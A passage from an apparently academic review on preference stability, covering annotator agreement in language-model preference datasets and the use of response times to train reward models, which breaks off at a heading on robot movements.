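Choosing between options might change how much a person likes them, which would make a reversal less likely. In a typical experiment, people rate a set of snacks, choose between pairs of them and then rate them again. On average, the chosen snack's rating rises relative to the rejected one's, particularly after a hard choice.

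Random errors in ratings can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person's true values for two snacks are 60 and 50, but errors lead them to rate both at 55 before choosing. They will probably choose the one they value at 60. If the errors in the second set of ratings average out, those ratings will be about 60 and 50, and the gap will appear to have grown by 10 points after the choice.

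Lee and Pezzulo cite evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. If it were, ratings from before and after the choice should predict the choice equally well, but the later ratings predict it better. They suggest that people consider new features while choosing. Someone might rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally for taste, then choose the orange because it is healthier. When they rate the two again, they are still considering health, so they rate the orange higher than before.

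To test this idea, they simulated choices with several drift-diffusion models and compared the results with data from 457 people. The median gap between the ratings in a pair was 0.21. In pairs with smaller gaps, people chose the higher-rated snack 76% of the time, in a median of 2.2 seconds. In pairs with larger gaps, they did so 93% of the time, in 2.0 seconds. After the choice, the gap in favour of the chosen snack grew by an average of 0.08 in the pairs with smaller gaps and shrank by 0.02 in those with larger gaps.

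Even the standard model, in which only noise can widen the gap, produced a larger increase for hard pairs than for easy ones. But it could not explain why the gap grows more when each snack is better on a different feature, such as taste or nutrition. Models with separate evidence for each feature could explain this, but they greatly overstated the increase for hard pairs (0.23 instead of 0.08). Lee and Pezzulo had no model of how people produce ratings, so they calculated the simulated increase from the evidence at the moment of choice. The simulations therefore show only that deliberation could change preferences in this way.

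Any real change of this kind would make repeated choices look more consistent than the original utility difference implies. Suppose someone is indifferent at first, but choosing an option shifts βΔ, the product of sensitivity and utility difference, by 0.4 in its favour. The person will then reverse the choice about 40% of the time instead of 50%.

If choosing an option strengthens a person's preference for it, that could partly explain why slow first answers are reversed more often. Earlier studies that Lee and Pezzulo cite found that ratings of the two options moved further apart after quick, confident choices than after slow, doubtful ones. A quick choice may therefore last partly because the person already liked the option more, and partly because choosing it strengthened that preference. The change seems to be greatest during deliberation and to fade somewhat by the time people rate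 the options again. If so, experiments that repeat a pair soon after the first choice will find fewer reversals than those that wait.

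## Agreement among people who compare language-model outputs

Companies that develop language models collect far more comparisons than any psychology experiment, but they rarely show the same person the same pair twice. They usually ask several annotators to judge each pair and report how often the annotators agree. This agreement can be used to estimate individual consistency only if people's choices differ from one another for the same reasons that one person's choices vary from day to day.

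The *quality gap* between two outputs is the difference in their quality, which researchers estimate from ratings, votes or a trained model. An annotator's *stated strength* is how much better they say the chosen output is, such as "slightly" or "much".

### How comparisons train a model

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia released. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had two of 17 language models answer each one. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five judged each pair. The annotators chose among six options, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could reject the answers as invalid but could not call a tie.

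Developers use such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the usual training formula. For each comparison, the model incurs a loss of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic curve. The difference between the two scores takes the place of βΔ, so this is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network supplies the utilities. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower it is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. Developers then adjust a language model so that its answers earn high scores.

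The formula can capture how close a pair is only if developers keep the dissenting judgments. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If developers train on every judgment, the average loss for this pair is lowest when A scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher than B. If they keep only the majority verdict, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, just as it would if every annotator had preferred A.

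### Agreement at each stated strength

If stated strength reflects the quality gap, annotators should agree more often about pairs on which others report strong preferences. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this with the Nvidia data in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They set aside one annotator's judgment of a pair and, where the others all favoured the same answer, checked whether that judgment favoured it too.

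| Average strength stated by the others (1 = slightly, 3 = much) | Judgments set aside | Favoured the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The measure of strength excludes the judgment it is meant to predict, but Wang and colleagues had already used all the judgments of a pair to decide whether to keep it. They scored each judgment from −3 to 3, with no zero, kept the three closest scores, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose two of the three remaining scores were +2, meaning the second answer was "better", and the other was −1, meaning the first was slightly better. The scores would differ by three points, so the pair would have been dropped.

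This rule allows disagreement only when one annotator says "slightly" in one direction and two say "slightly" in the other. The rule therefore guarantees the two figures of 100%, and the 96.35% is too high as well. By these counts, only about 118 of the 2,467 pairs in the test had a dissenter. Khorasani and colleagues do warn that their result holds only where the remaining annotators agree and does not imply universal agreement in the dataset.

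The same filter inflates the dataset's main agreement figure, a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises large differences much more than small ones, so it drops only a little when one person says "slightly A" and another says "slightly B". Wang and colleagues attribute the high value partly to the removal of outlying judgments and disputed pairs.

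For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate course to compare 720 pairs of answers from a 2022 dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Two annotators scored each pair from −2 to 2, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.43. Removing the 13% of pairs on which the two scores were three or four points apart raised kappa to 0.72.

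Reported agreement is lower for other datasets because researchers have published figures for all the judgments. MultiPref, which Yizhong Wang, Lester James Miranda and others released in 2024, contains about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators could call a tie, and otherwise said whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref. For HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, they obtained the judgments that the public release had left out and found a kappa of 0.389.

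| Data | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, filtered | 40,476 | 3, chosen from 3 to 5 | 0.89 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 0.39 |
| MultiPref, unfiltered | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic pairs, unfiltered | 720 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Anthropic pairs, filtered | about 630 | 2 | 0.72 |

These projects used different scales, so small differences between the rows mean little. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing answers directly, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between one person's two ratings as that person's preference. Still, the filtered datasets are clearly in a different range from the unfiltered ones.

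*SocialArena* (2026) used three annotators per pair and four possible labels, without levels of strength. All three chose the same label for 39% of pairs, and exactly two did for another 53%, so two annotators picked at random would agree 57% of the time. *SocialArena* describes this as high consistency because random guessing among four labels would give 25%. But 25% is a low baseline, because two annotators who mostly used only two of the labels would agree about half the time by chance.

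### What annotators mean by "slightly better"

A strength label is also an imperfect measure of the quality gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instructed annotators to choose "slightly better" when the difference was "minor or a matter of personal preference". An annotator who strongly dislikes long answers could give the same label as one who can hardly tell the two answers apart. Other annotators would disagree with both of them, but only the one who can hardly tell the answers apart would be likely to choose differently if asked again.

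Training can also affect how annotators use the labels. In HelpSteer3, one company supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and their average scores cluster around "better" in either direction. Another company supplied the annotators for prompts in languages other than English, and their scores cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have taught its annotators to give firmer judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the models' answers.

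If agreement among several people is a better guide to the quality gap than one person's label, it should be more useful for training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on MultiPref. Its method ranks comparisons by strength of preference and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger ones. Ranking them by agreement among the four annotators raised the model's performance on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Ranking them by stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

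Agreement's advantage over stated strength may come partly from pooling four judgments, while a strength label comes from one person. Stated strength also gave Kaufmann and colleagues fewer useful rankings to learn from, because a ranking needs comparisons with different labels and one label was much more common than the other.

### What 70% agreement can mean

An agreement rate is an average over pairs and people, so very different situations can produce the same rate. For example, if every pair is moderately hard and each of two annotators picks the better answer with probability 0.82, the formula given earlier puts their agreement rate at 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%. They would also agree on 70% of pairs if 40% of the pairs had an obvious winner and the other 60% were exact ties, because they would agree on all of the first group and half of the second.

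People can also disagree without any noise in their choices. If 82% of people always prefer the first answer in each pair and 18% always prefer the second, two people picked at random agree 70% of the time, even though nobody ever reverses a choice.

| What lies behind 70% agreement | Four annotators split 2–2 | Same person repeats their answer | Best possible prediction of one judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
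| Every pair is moderately hard for everyone | 13.5% | 70% | 82% |
| 40% obvious pairs, 60% exact ties | 22.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 82% of people always prefer one answer, 18% the other | 13.5% | 100% | 82% |

Adding a third annotator does not help distinguish these cases. Three annotators agree unanimously on 55% of pairs in all of them, because when there are only two possible answers, the agreement rate between two people determines the rate for three. A fourth annotator does help, because ties split four people evenly more often than moderately hard pairs do. Datasets like MultiPref can therefore partly distinguish the first two rows. No number of annotators can distinguish the first row from the last if each person judges each pair only once.

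More annotators per pair would help developers in the first case, since the majority of three would pick the better answer 91% of the time, compared with 82% for one annotator. For exact ties, extra votes only add more random choices. When people have fixed differences in taste, extra votes identify the more popular answer more reliably, but a model trained on it will still disappoint the same 18% of people.

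### Large gaps on which people still split

In MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite answers in about 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all pairs, at least one annotator considered the first answer significantly better and at least one other considered the second significantly better. The same happened in 15% of pairs in HelpSteer2. This looks like strong evidence that tastes differ, since people who strongly prefer opposite answers do not seem to be choosing between closely matched answers.

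Noise can produce the same pattern, however. Suppose an annotator calls a tie when the momentary difference between the answers is below 0.5, reports a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and reports a significant one above that. Zhang and colleagues use these cut-offs to train one of their models. If two answers are equally good and the noise follows the standard logistic curve, an annotator has an 18% chance of significantly preferring the first answer and an 18% chance of significantly preferring the second. Among four annotators, there is a 27% chance that at least one significantly prefers the first and at least one other significantly prefers the second. If 40% of the pairs in MultiPref were exact ties with this much noise, that would account for the 11% without any lasting difference in taste.

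The better evidence that taste explains the disagreement comes from the disputed answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. Formatting was a likely cause in 20% and 32% of the samples, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

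Unclear prompts accounted for another 20% and 22%. One user told the models to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One model described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. An annotator's choice here depends on how they understand the request, so two annotators can disagree even when both see a wide quality gap.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' errors. Their evidence makes this plausible but does not prove it. A researcher can see that one answer is seven times as long as the other, but cannot tell whether the annotator who chose the long one would choose it again. When the researchers independently labelled the causes of the disagreements, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

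Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores can identify the disputed pairs. If near-ties caused most of the disagreement, the models should give the two answers in a disputed pair similar scores. They measured this on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that small score differences identify the disputed pairs perfectly. On MultiPref, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

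This is evidence against near-ties as the main cause, but it is weaker than it may seem. The models agreed with individual annotators' choices only about 65% of the time, so their scores are a crude guide to the quality gap. The test also treats a pair as undisputed if everyone called it a tie or had only a slight preference. Many near-ties were therefore counted as undisputed, although small score differences were supposed to identify the disputed pairs.

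One remedy is to give each answer a spread as well as an average score. Zhang and colleagues propose a model that combines the two answers' spreads as Thurstone's law does, including the correlation between them. Their model scored 0.615 at recognising disputed pairs in MultiPref and predicted annotators' choices about as well as the ordinary model. The spread in their model still mixes differences between people with noise in each person's judgment.

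Khorasani and colleagues model noise as depending on the prompt, so an unclear prompt can lower agreement even if the quality gap stays the same. But 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data have only one pair of answers. That is too little data to estimate each prompt's noise separately, so they have to predict it from the prompt's other features.

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest a simple way to separate near-ties from matters of taste before anyone votes, which is to distinguish answers that paraphrase each other from prompts that allow several different correct answers. An annotator choosing between paraphrases should often reverse their choice when asked again. A request for a poem may divide people just as evenly, but someone who prefers rhyme will probably make the same choice a week later. The reward model they tested predicted people's preferences poorly in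 both situations, so a developer could not tell from its errors alone which one applied.

Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that few pairs are inherently ambiguous. Their annotators judged 720 pairs both by comparing the two answers and by rating each answer separately. If some pairs were inherently ambiguous, people should have disagreed about the same ones in both tasks, but the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two tasks was only 0.2.

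But we should expect a low correlation with only two annotators per pair. Suppose half the pairs are exact ties, on which two people disagree 50% of the time, and the other half are easy pairs, on which they disagree 10% of the time. If the same people judged every pair twice, with independent noise each time, the correlation between disagreement in the two rounds would be 0.19. The low correlation is therefore compatible with large, lasting differences in how ambiguous the pairs are.

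### Careless annotators

Careless work lowers agreement mostly on easy pairs. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, two annotators will agree on an obvious pair about 90% of the time instead of always. On an exact tie, carelessness makes no difference, because people agree half the time anyway. Researchers can therefore detect carelessness by including questions that any attentive person would answer the same way. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, and some of the pairs were identical. In one round, annotators gave the identical pairs a 5 in 15 of 16 judgments.

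How annotators read can also help distinguish carelessness from difficulty. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the answers, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice. Re-reading may reflect care, and switching may reflect indecision over a close pair. Similarly, people in the line experiments looked more often at lines of similar length. These are only associations, and a long or confusing answer could affect both reading and agreement.

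A developer could also check annotators by giving them some pairs twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses this method mathematically and compares it with checking annotators against an expert. Comparing annotators only with themselves avoids penalising them for unusual tastes. However, an honest annotator who receives many near-ties will look unreliable, while someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will look perfectly consistent. Using pairs with a wide quality gap would solve the first problem but not the second.

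### The same annotator, twice

Few researchers who study language-model outputs have asked the same person to judge a pair twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev come close, because they had the same students judge the same pairs in a rating task and a comparison task. A student's comparison matched the preference implied by their own ratings, counting ties, in 60% of cases. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed only slightly less often, in 59% of cases.

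Many of these mismatches involve a tie, such as equal ratings followed by a definite choice. If only outright contradictions are counted, students contradicted themselves across the two tasks in 12% of cases. Two different students contradicted each other in 19% of cases when comparing and 14% when rating. Lasting differences in taste therefore seem to have added fairly little to the disagreement in this dataset. But the students switched tasks rather than repeating the same one, and someone may judge an answer differently when a better or worse one is beside it.

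*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that people who scored several similar prompts in two other datasets were often inconsistent. It proposes using each annotator's inconsistency to judge whether their answers express a real preference. However, an annotator may have good reason to score similar prompts differently.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* repeated exact pairs of answers after a substantial delay, with their order reversed, and each annotator's ratings were highly stable. Different annotators agreed only weakly about how similar two answers were in meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed better about similarity of form (0.61). People who are consistent with themselves but not with each other probably understand the question differently. However, these annotators judged similarity, and their preferences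 might have been less stable.

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength stated the first time | Pairs | Preferred the same answer three days later |
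|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

Agreement was higher for strong preferences than for slight ones, as expected, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 41% to 74% for slight preferences and from 60% to 84% for strong ones. The figures are even less certain because the judgments came from only ten people.

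The results also give only upper limits on the reversal rates: 41% for slight preferences and 26% for strong ones. Participants could say that the answers were about the same, so some of those who did not repeat their choice may have moved to a tie instead of choosing the other answer. Even so, the low consistency of the strong preferences is notable, because participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Differences in taste between people also cannot explain why some participants did not prefer an answer they had called much better three days earlier.

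Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong ones. It predicted 72.8% of these correctly, close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that participants repeated. The model may still have had room to improve, because the highest possible accuracy depends on which pairs participants were inconsistent about. If every pair was equally hard, a repeat rate of 73.9% means that each person chose their usual favourite about 85% of the time, so a perfect model could predict about 85% of choices. If about half the pairs were exact ties and the rest were obvious, no model could do better than about 74%.

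## Response time as a signal in preference data

Developers rarely ask an annotator to judge the same pair of answers twice, but they can easily record how long each judgment takes. In the laboratory, people take longer to choose between closely matched lines, snacks or lotteries. If annotators behave the same way, a developer could use the time taken over a single judgment to estimate how much better the chosen answer is.

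### Dividing choices by time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combine choices and times in a simple formula. They start from the basic drift-diffusion model, with drift v and boundaries at +a and −a. Each choice counts as +1 if the person picks the first option and −1 if they pick the second. The mean of these scores is tanh(av), and the mean decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av). Dividing one by the other gives

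mean score / mean decision time = v/a

If a person's boundary stays the same for every pair, v/a ranks their preferences by strength just as v would.

Suppose a = 1 and someone judges two pairs ten times each, with a drift of 2 for one pair and 4 for the other. They will probably choose their favourite in each pair every time, so you cannot tell from the choices which preference is stronger. But the mean decision times are about 0.48 and 0.25. Dividing a mean score of 1 by these times gives 2.1 and 4.0, close to the true drifts.

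Customers skip nearly all the products that online shops recommend, so a shop can learn little from a skip alone about how much the customer disliked the product. But a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' formulas also show how much information response times add. With many answers to one pair, the variance of the estimated drift is inversely proportional to the information in each answer. With a = 1, this information equals 4p(1 − p) for choices alone, where p is the probability of choosing the better option. For choices and times together, it equals the mean decision time. The table divides the information from choices and times together by the information from choices alone.

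| Drift, v | Accuracy | Untimed answers needed to match one timed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 186 |

Response times add little information when two options are nearly tied, because average response time barely changes around a tie. They help most with easy pairs, where people almost always make the same choice but still differ in speed.

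A developer who records only choices could instead look for closely matched pairs, where choices are most informative. But Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that people take longer over such pairs, and that the developer does not know in advance which pairs they are. If the developer also records response times, every second of deliberation is equally informative in the model, whether the pair is hard or easy.

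### Learning from one answer per pair

The formula uses averages over repeated answers, but annotators usually judge each pair only once. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) therefore train a model to predict the mean decision time for any pair and use its predictions to train a reward model. Errors in the predicted times can distort the estimated preferences. For example, if the time model predicts 1.1 seconds for a pair whose true mean is 1 second, dividing by the prediction makes the estimated preference about 9% too weak.

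To reduce such errors, they first train a rough reward model on choices alone. They then choose the final score difference r to minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the actual decision time, t is the predicted time and r₀ is the rough model's score difference. The middle term uses the gap between actual and predicted times to correct the estimate. If the predicted time is 10% too long and the rough score difference is 10% too small, the final estimate is only about 1% too small, because the two errors multiply.

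Sawarni and colleagues prove that, at least when scores are a linear function of an answer's features, the variance of estimates based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true score differences. When response times are included, the variance grows only in proportion to those differences. The table above suggests why, since choices without response times lose nearly all their value when a preference is strong.

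### Simulated and measured times

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their formula with a program that has a limited time to find a person's favourite item. The program presents pairs of items, discards those with the lowest estimated utilities and continues until one remains. They based the tests on three laboratory datasets. In one, 42 people chose between gambles on foods, and in another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed snack. The third came from the 39 students in Krajbich and colleagues' snack experiment. In all three, the program found the favourite more reliably when it used response times.

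However, the researchers used the real answers only to fit a drift-diffusion model to each person. They then simulated new choices and response times from these models, so the simulated data exactly followed the equations behind the formula. The tests therefore show how much response times would help if people behaved like the model, with realistic drifts and boundaries, but not whether people do behave that way.

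Sawarni and colleagues also used only simulated response times. Their most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of model-generated images and their written prompts. The researchers treated scores from an existing reward model as the true values and simulated choices and response times from the differences between those scores. Adding response times made the learned scores more accurate.

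Some small-scale evidence comes from measured response times. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, recorded 30 people as they compared mobile phone contracts. Their model combines choices, response times and how long people looked at each feature of the contracts. They report that models matched people's preferences better when they included this timing and attention data. They also cite the economist John Clithero, who found in 2018 that response times improved predictions of choices. Clithero tested whether a model fitted to 31 people's yes-or-no answers about 17 snacks could predict their choices between pairs.

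In one version of Jiang and colleagues' model, mean response time falls by a constant proportion for each extra unit of utility difference, so the time curve is steepest at a tie. In the drift-diffusion model, which they do not rely on, the curve is flat at a tie. Response times may therefore be useful even if the exact shape of the curve is unknown, as long as people generally answer faster when their preference is stronger.

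### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann and colleagues built their method, ResponseRank, on this weaker assumption. When it uses response times, it compares only judgments by the same annotator, because people work at different speeds. If an annotator takes 20 seconds over one pair and 50 over another, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the larger score difference.

For two comparisons by the same annotator, training tries to maximise

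exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1)

where s₁ is how much higher the model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one in the faster comparison, and s₂ is the same difference in the slower comparison. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the expression equals 0.49. If the two values are the other way round, it equals only 0.22. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training would treat these two cases as equally good, because both agree with the annotator's choices by the same total margin. The 1 in each denominator represents a score difference of zero and discourages the model from scoring a rejected answer above a chosen one. When there is only one comparison to rank, the method reduces to ordinary training.

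Kaufmann and colleagues first tried ResponseRank on simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. When they generated choices and times from a drift-diffusion model, a model trained in the ordinary way on 50 comparisons predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly. Ranking each annotator's answers separately by speed raised this to 77.7%, but ranking everyone's answers together lowered it to 69.9%. With a less noisy simulation of response times, ranking within annotators improved accuracy more, from 76.9% to 80.8%. Although speed reflected preference by design in these simulations, the benefit still depended on how noisy the times were and on whether the researchers allowed for differences between annotators.

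They then trained on MultiPref, drawing one of the four annotators' choices at random for each pair and dropping ties. They tried ranking comparisons by agreement, stated strength, and response time, and used a random order as a control. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on material from outside MultiPref.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
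|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Ranking by response time lowered the score by 5.4 points compared with ordinary training, but a random ranking lowered it by almost as much, so the recorded times were probably uninformative rather than misleading. An uninformative ranking still does harm because it forces the reward model to learn arbitrary differences in strength.

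On pairs held back from MultiPref itself, ranking by response time scored 72.4%, compared with 70.9% for ordinary training. Random ranking scored 72.2%, and ordinary training reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped it after two passes through the data instead of three. Any ranking seems to limit how closely the model fits the quirks of its training data, so the improvement over ordinary training is not evidence that the response times contained useful information.

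The 3.0-point gain from agreement shows that the method can work on real data when the signal is good. With agreement, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. But measuring agreement took four judgments per pair, so the model needed 2.8 times as many judgments overall. Response time would require far fewer judgments if it worked, because a developer can record it with the single judgment per pair that ordinary training already needs.

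Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using agreement without a ranking, by training the reward model to predict a higher probability for choices on which annotators agreed more. This added only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. An informative signal of preference strength can therefore do little for a reward model if developers use it in the wrong way.

### What the recorded times include

In the snack experiments, students could take in two pictures almost immediately, so most of the response time reflected the choice itself. MultiPref recorded the total time an annotator spent on a pair. This included reading the prompt and both answers, choosing between them, saying how strong the preference was, comparing the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and giving reasons.

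Differences in reading time could easily hide the effect of closeness. In Krajbich and colleagues' experiment, people chose 0.21 seconds faster when the ratings of two snacks differed by one more point. At 240 words a minute, reading one extra word takes 0.25 seconds, which would cancel out that difference. People may hesitate longer over written answers than over snacks, but the amount of text can also vary by hundreds of words from one MultiPref pair to another.

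Variable reading times can make estimates from choices and times worse than estimates from choices alone. Suppose annotators choose the better answer 98% of the time on an easy pair that takes 60 seconds to read, and 73% of the time on a hard pair that takes 10 seconds. Deciding adds 1.2 seconds for the easy pair and 2.3 for the hard one. If a developer doesn't subtract the reading time, the formula gives 0.96/61.2, or 0.016, for the easy pair and 0.46/12.3, or 0.037, for the hard one. This reverses the correct order, which the choices alone would have given.

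This problem hardly arose in Li, Zhang and colleagues' simulations. Their program performed about equally well whether or not it was given the non-decision time, but each simulated person's non-decision time was the same for every pair. Adding a constant to all the times leaves easy pairs faster than hard ones. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. They state that errors in it have only a second-order effect on their method. That is reassuring if the errors are small, but less so when reading takes many times longer than deciding.

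### Which explanations could the study test?

Kaufmann and colleagues could test whether text length was obscuring a link between response time and strength of preference. They used agreement among the four annotators as a stand-in for true strength of preference and calculated its correlation with response time. A negative correlation means annotators answered faster when agreement was higher.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
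|---|---|
| Response time and text length, within annotators | +0.47 |
| Response time and agreement, all judgments | −0.05 |
| Response time and agreement, within annotators | −0.08 |
| Response time and agreement, within annotators and groups of similar length | −0.05 |

Annotators clearly took longer over longer texts and agreed slightly less about them, so length probably accounts for some of the small correlation between speed and agreement. The correlation was even weaker among texts of similar length, which suggests that length was not hiding a strong link.

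This test did not completely remove the effect of reading time. The researchers sorted the pairs into eight groups by length, but texts within a group could still take quite different times to read. Annotators may also skim some long answers and study some short ones closely. Using up to 32 groups did not improve the reward model, but with 32, 42% of the comparisons had no partner to be ranked against.

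Because Kaufmann and colleagues knew who had made each judgment, they could also test whether differences in speed between annotators explained the failure. Comparing judgments within annotators strengthened the correlation only from −0.05 to −0.08, so these differences explain little of it. When they ignored annotators' identities, response time did worse than random ranking on the held-back MultiPref pairs. They suggest that some fast annotators may have worked carelessly, in which case the method would have wrongly counted their quick answers as strong preferences.

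Grouping judgments by annotator does not account for changes in one person's speed. People in the lottery experiments answered faster as the pairs became familiar, and annotators may speed up as they learn the task or slow down as they tire. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that ResponseRank could also group judgments by session, which would remove some of this variation.

The study could not test whether the extra questions hid the signal, because MultiPref has only one total time per judgment, but they could have. Suppose the time spent choosing has a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a correlation of −0.4 with agreement. If the rest of the recorded time varies independently with a standard deviation of 25 seconds, the correlation between total time and agreement falls to −0.08, the same as Kaufmann and colleagues found within annotators. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with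 a useful signal in the time spent choosing or with no signal.

Pauses could also have distorted the response times. Kaufmann and colleagues describe removing long texts and ties, but no filter for implausibly long times. Ranking the times limits their effect, because a ten-minute break counts no more than a slight delay. If annotators took a long break during one comparison in five, and the times were otherwise perfect guides to preference strength, about 18% of two-item rankings would be in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random rankings. Pauses alone are therefore unlikely to have made the ranking useless, unless they were very common.

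Annotators may also take a long time for reasons other than closeness. An annotator who spends five minutes testing two pieces of code may discover that one does not run and then have a very strong preference for the other. This resembles Rubinstein's puzzles, where slower answers were often better because people needed time to notice something. People choosing between snacks make fewer discoveries of this kind, so the link between response speed and strength of preference could be weaker for language-model outputs than for snacks, even if response times were measured perfectly.

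Agreement is also an imperfect standard for these tests because it describes a group, while response time describes one person. Someone who firmly prefers short answers might quickly choose one even if the other three annotators prefer the long one. MultiPref also includes how strongly each annotator said they preferred their choice, and comparing people's times with their own statements would avoid this problem. This doesn't change the poor result on RewardBench 2, but it makes the weak correlations less informative about whether each annotator's speed reflected their own preference.

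### Recording time for future datasets

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times, and argues that developers should start logging them because this requires very little extra equipment. MultiPref shows that recording only a total time is not enough. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend trying tasks with simpler procedures, such as a single forced choice. A developer who has further questions could ask them after recording when the annotator first chooses.

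Separate time stamps would not fully isolate decision time, because people start forming preferences while they read. An annotator may dislike the second answer after one sentence and stop reading, or may finish both answers before starting to compare them. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn that attention can vary in online work, and suggest using eye tracking to identify unreliable times. Eye tracking would help in a laboratory but would remove much of the cost advantage for large datasets.

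Pooling data from annotators with different preferences can also make the estimated average drift too low. Suppose half of a group has a drift of 4 towards answer A and the other half has a drift of 1 towards answer B, with a = 1 for everyone. The average drift is 1.5 towards A, but only 56% of choices favour A, which suggests a drift of 0.12 if a developer treats the group as one person. Dividing the group's mean score by its mean decision time raises the estimate to 0.24, which is still far too low.

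*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes an estimator for the average preference in such a group. The estimator does not require a record of who gave which answer, and it estimates the boundary from the same data. However, it assumes that all annotators share one boundary. If some are more cautious than others, their slower answers could look like weaker preferences, and the estimated average would give their tastes too little weight.

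*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times, to let a model adapt to a new type of person from examples of that person's choices. It proves that choices alone cannot guarantee correct adaptation to every new type, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if people follow a drift-diffusion model with known boundaries. It also assumes that several annotators have identical preferences, so that their answers can be averaged. As with the earlier estimators, the benefit depends on recorded times that mostly reflect the choice, and MultiPref's do not appear to.

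## Comparing robot movements

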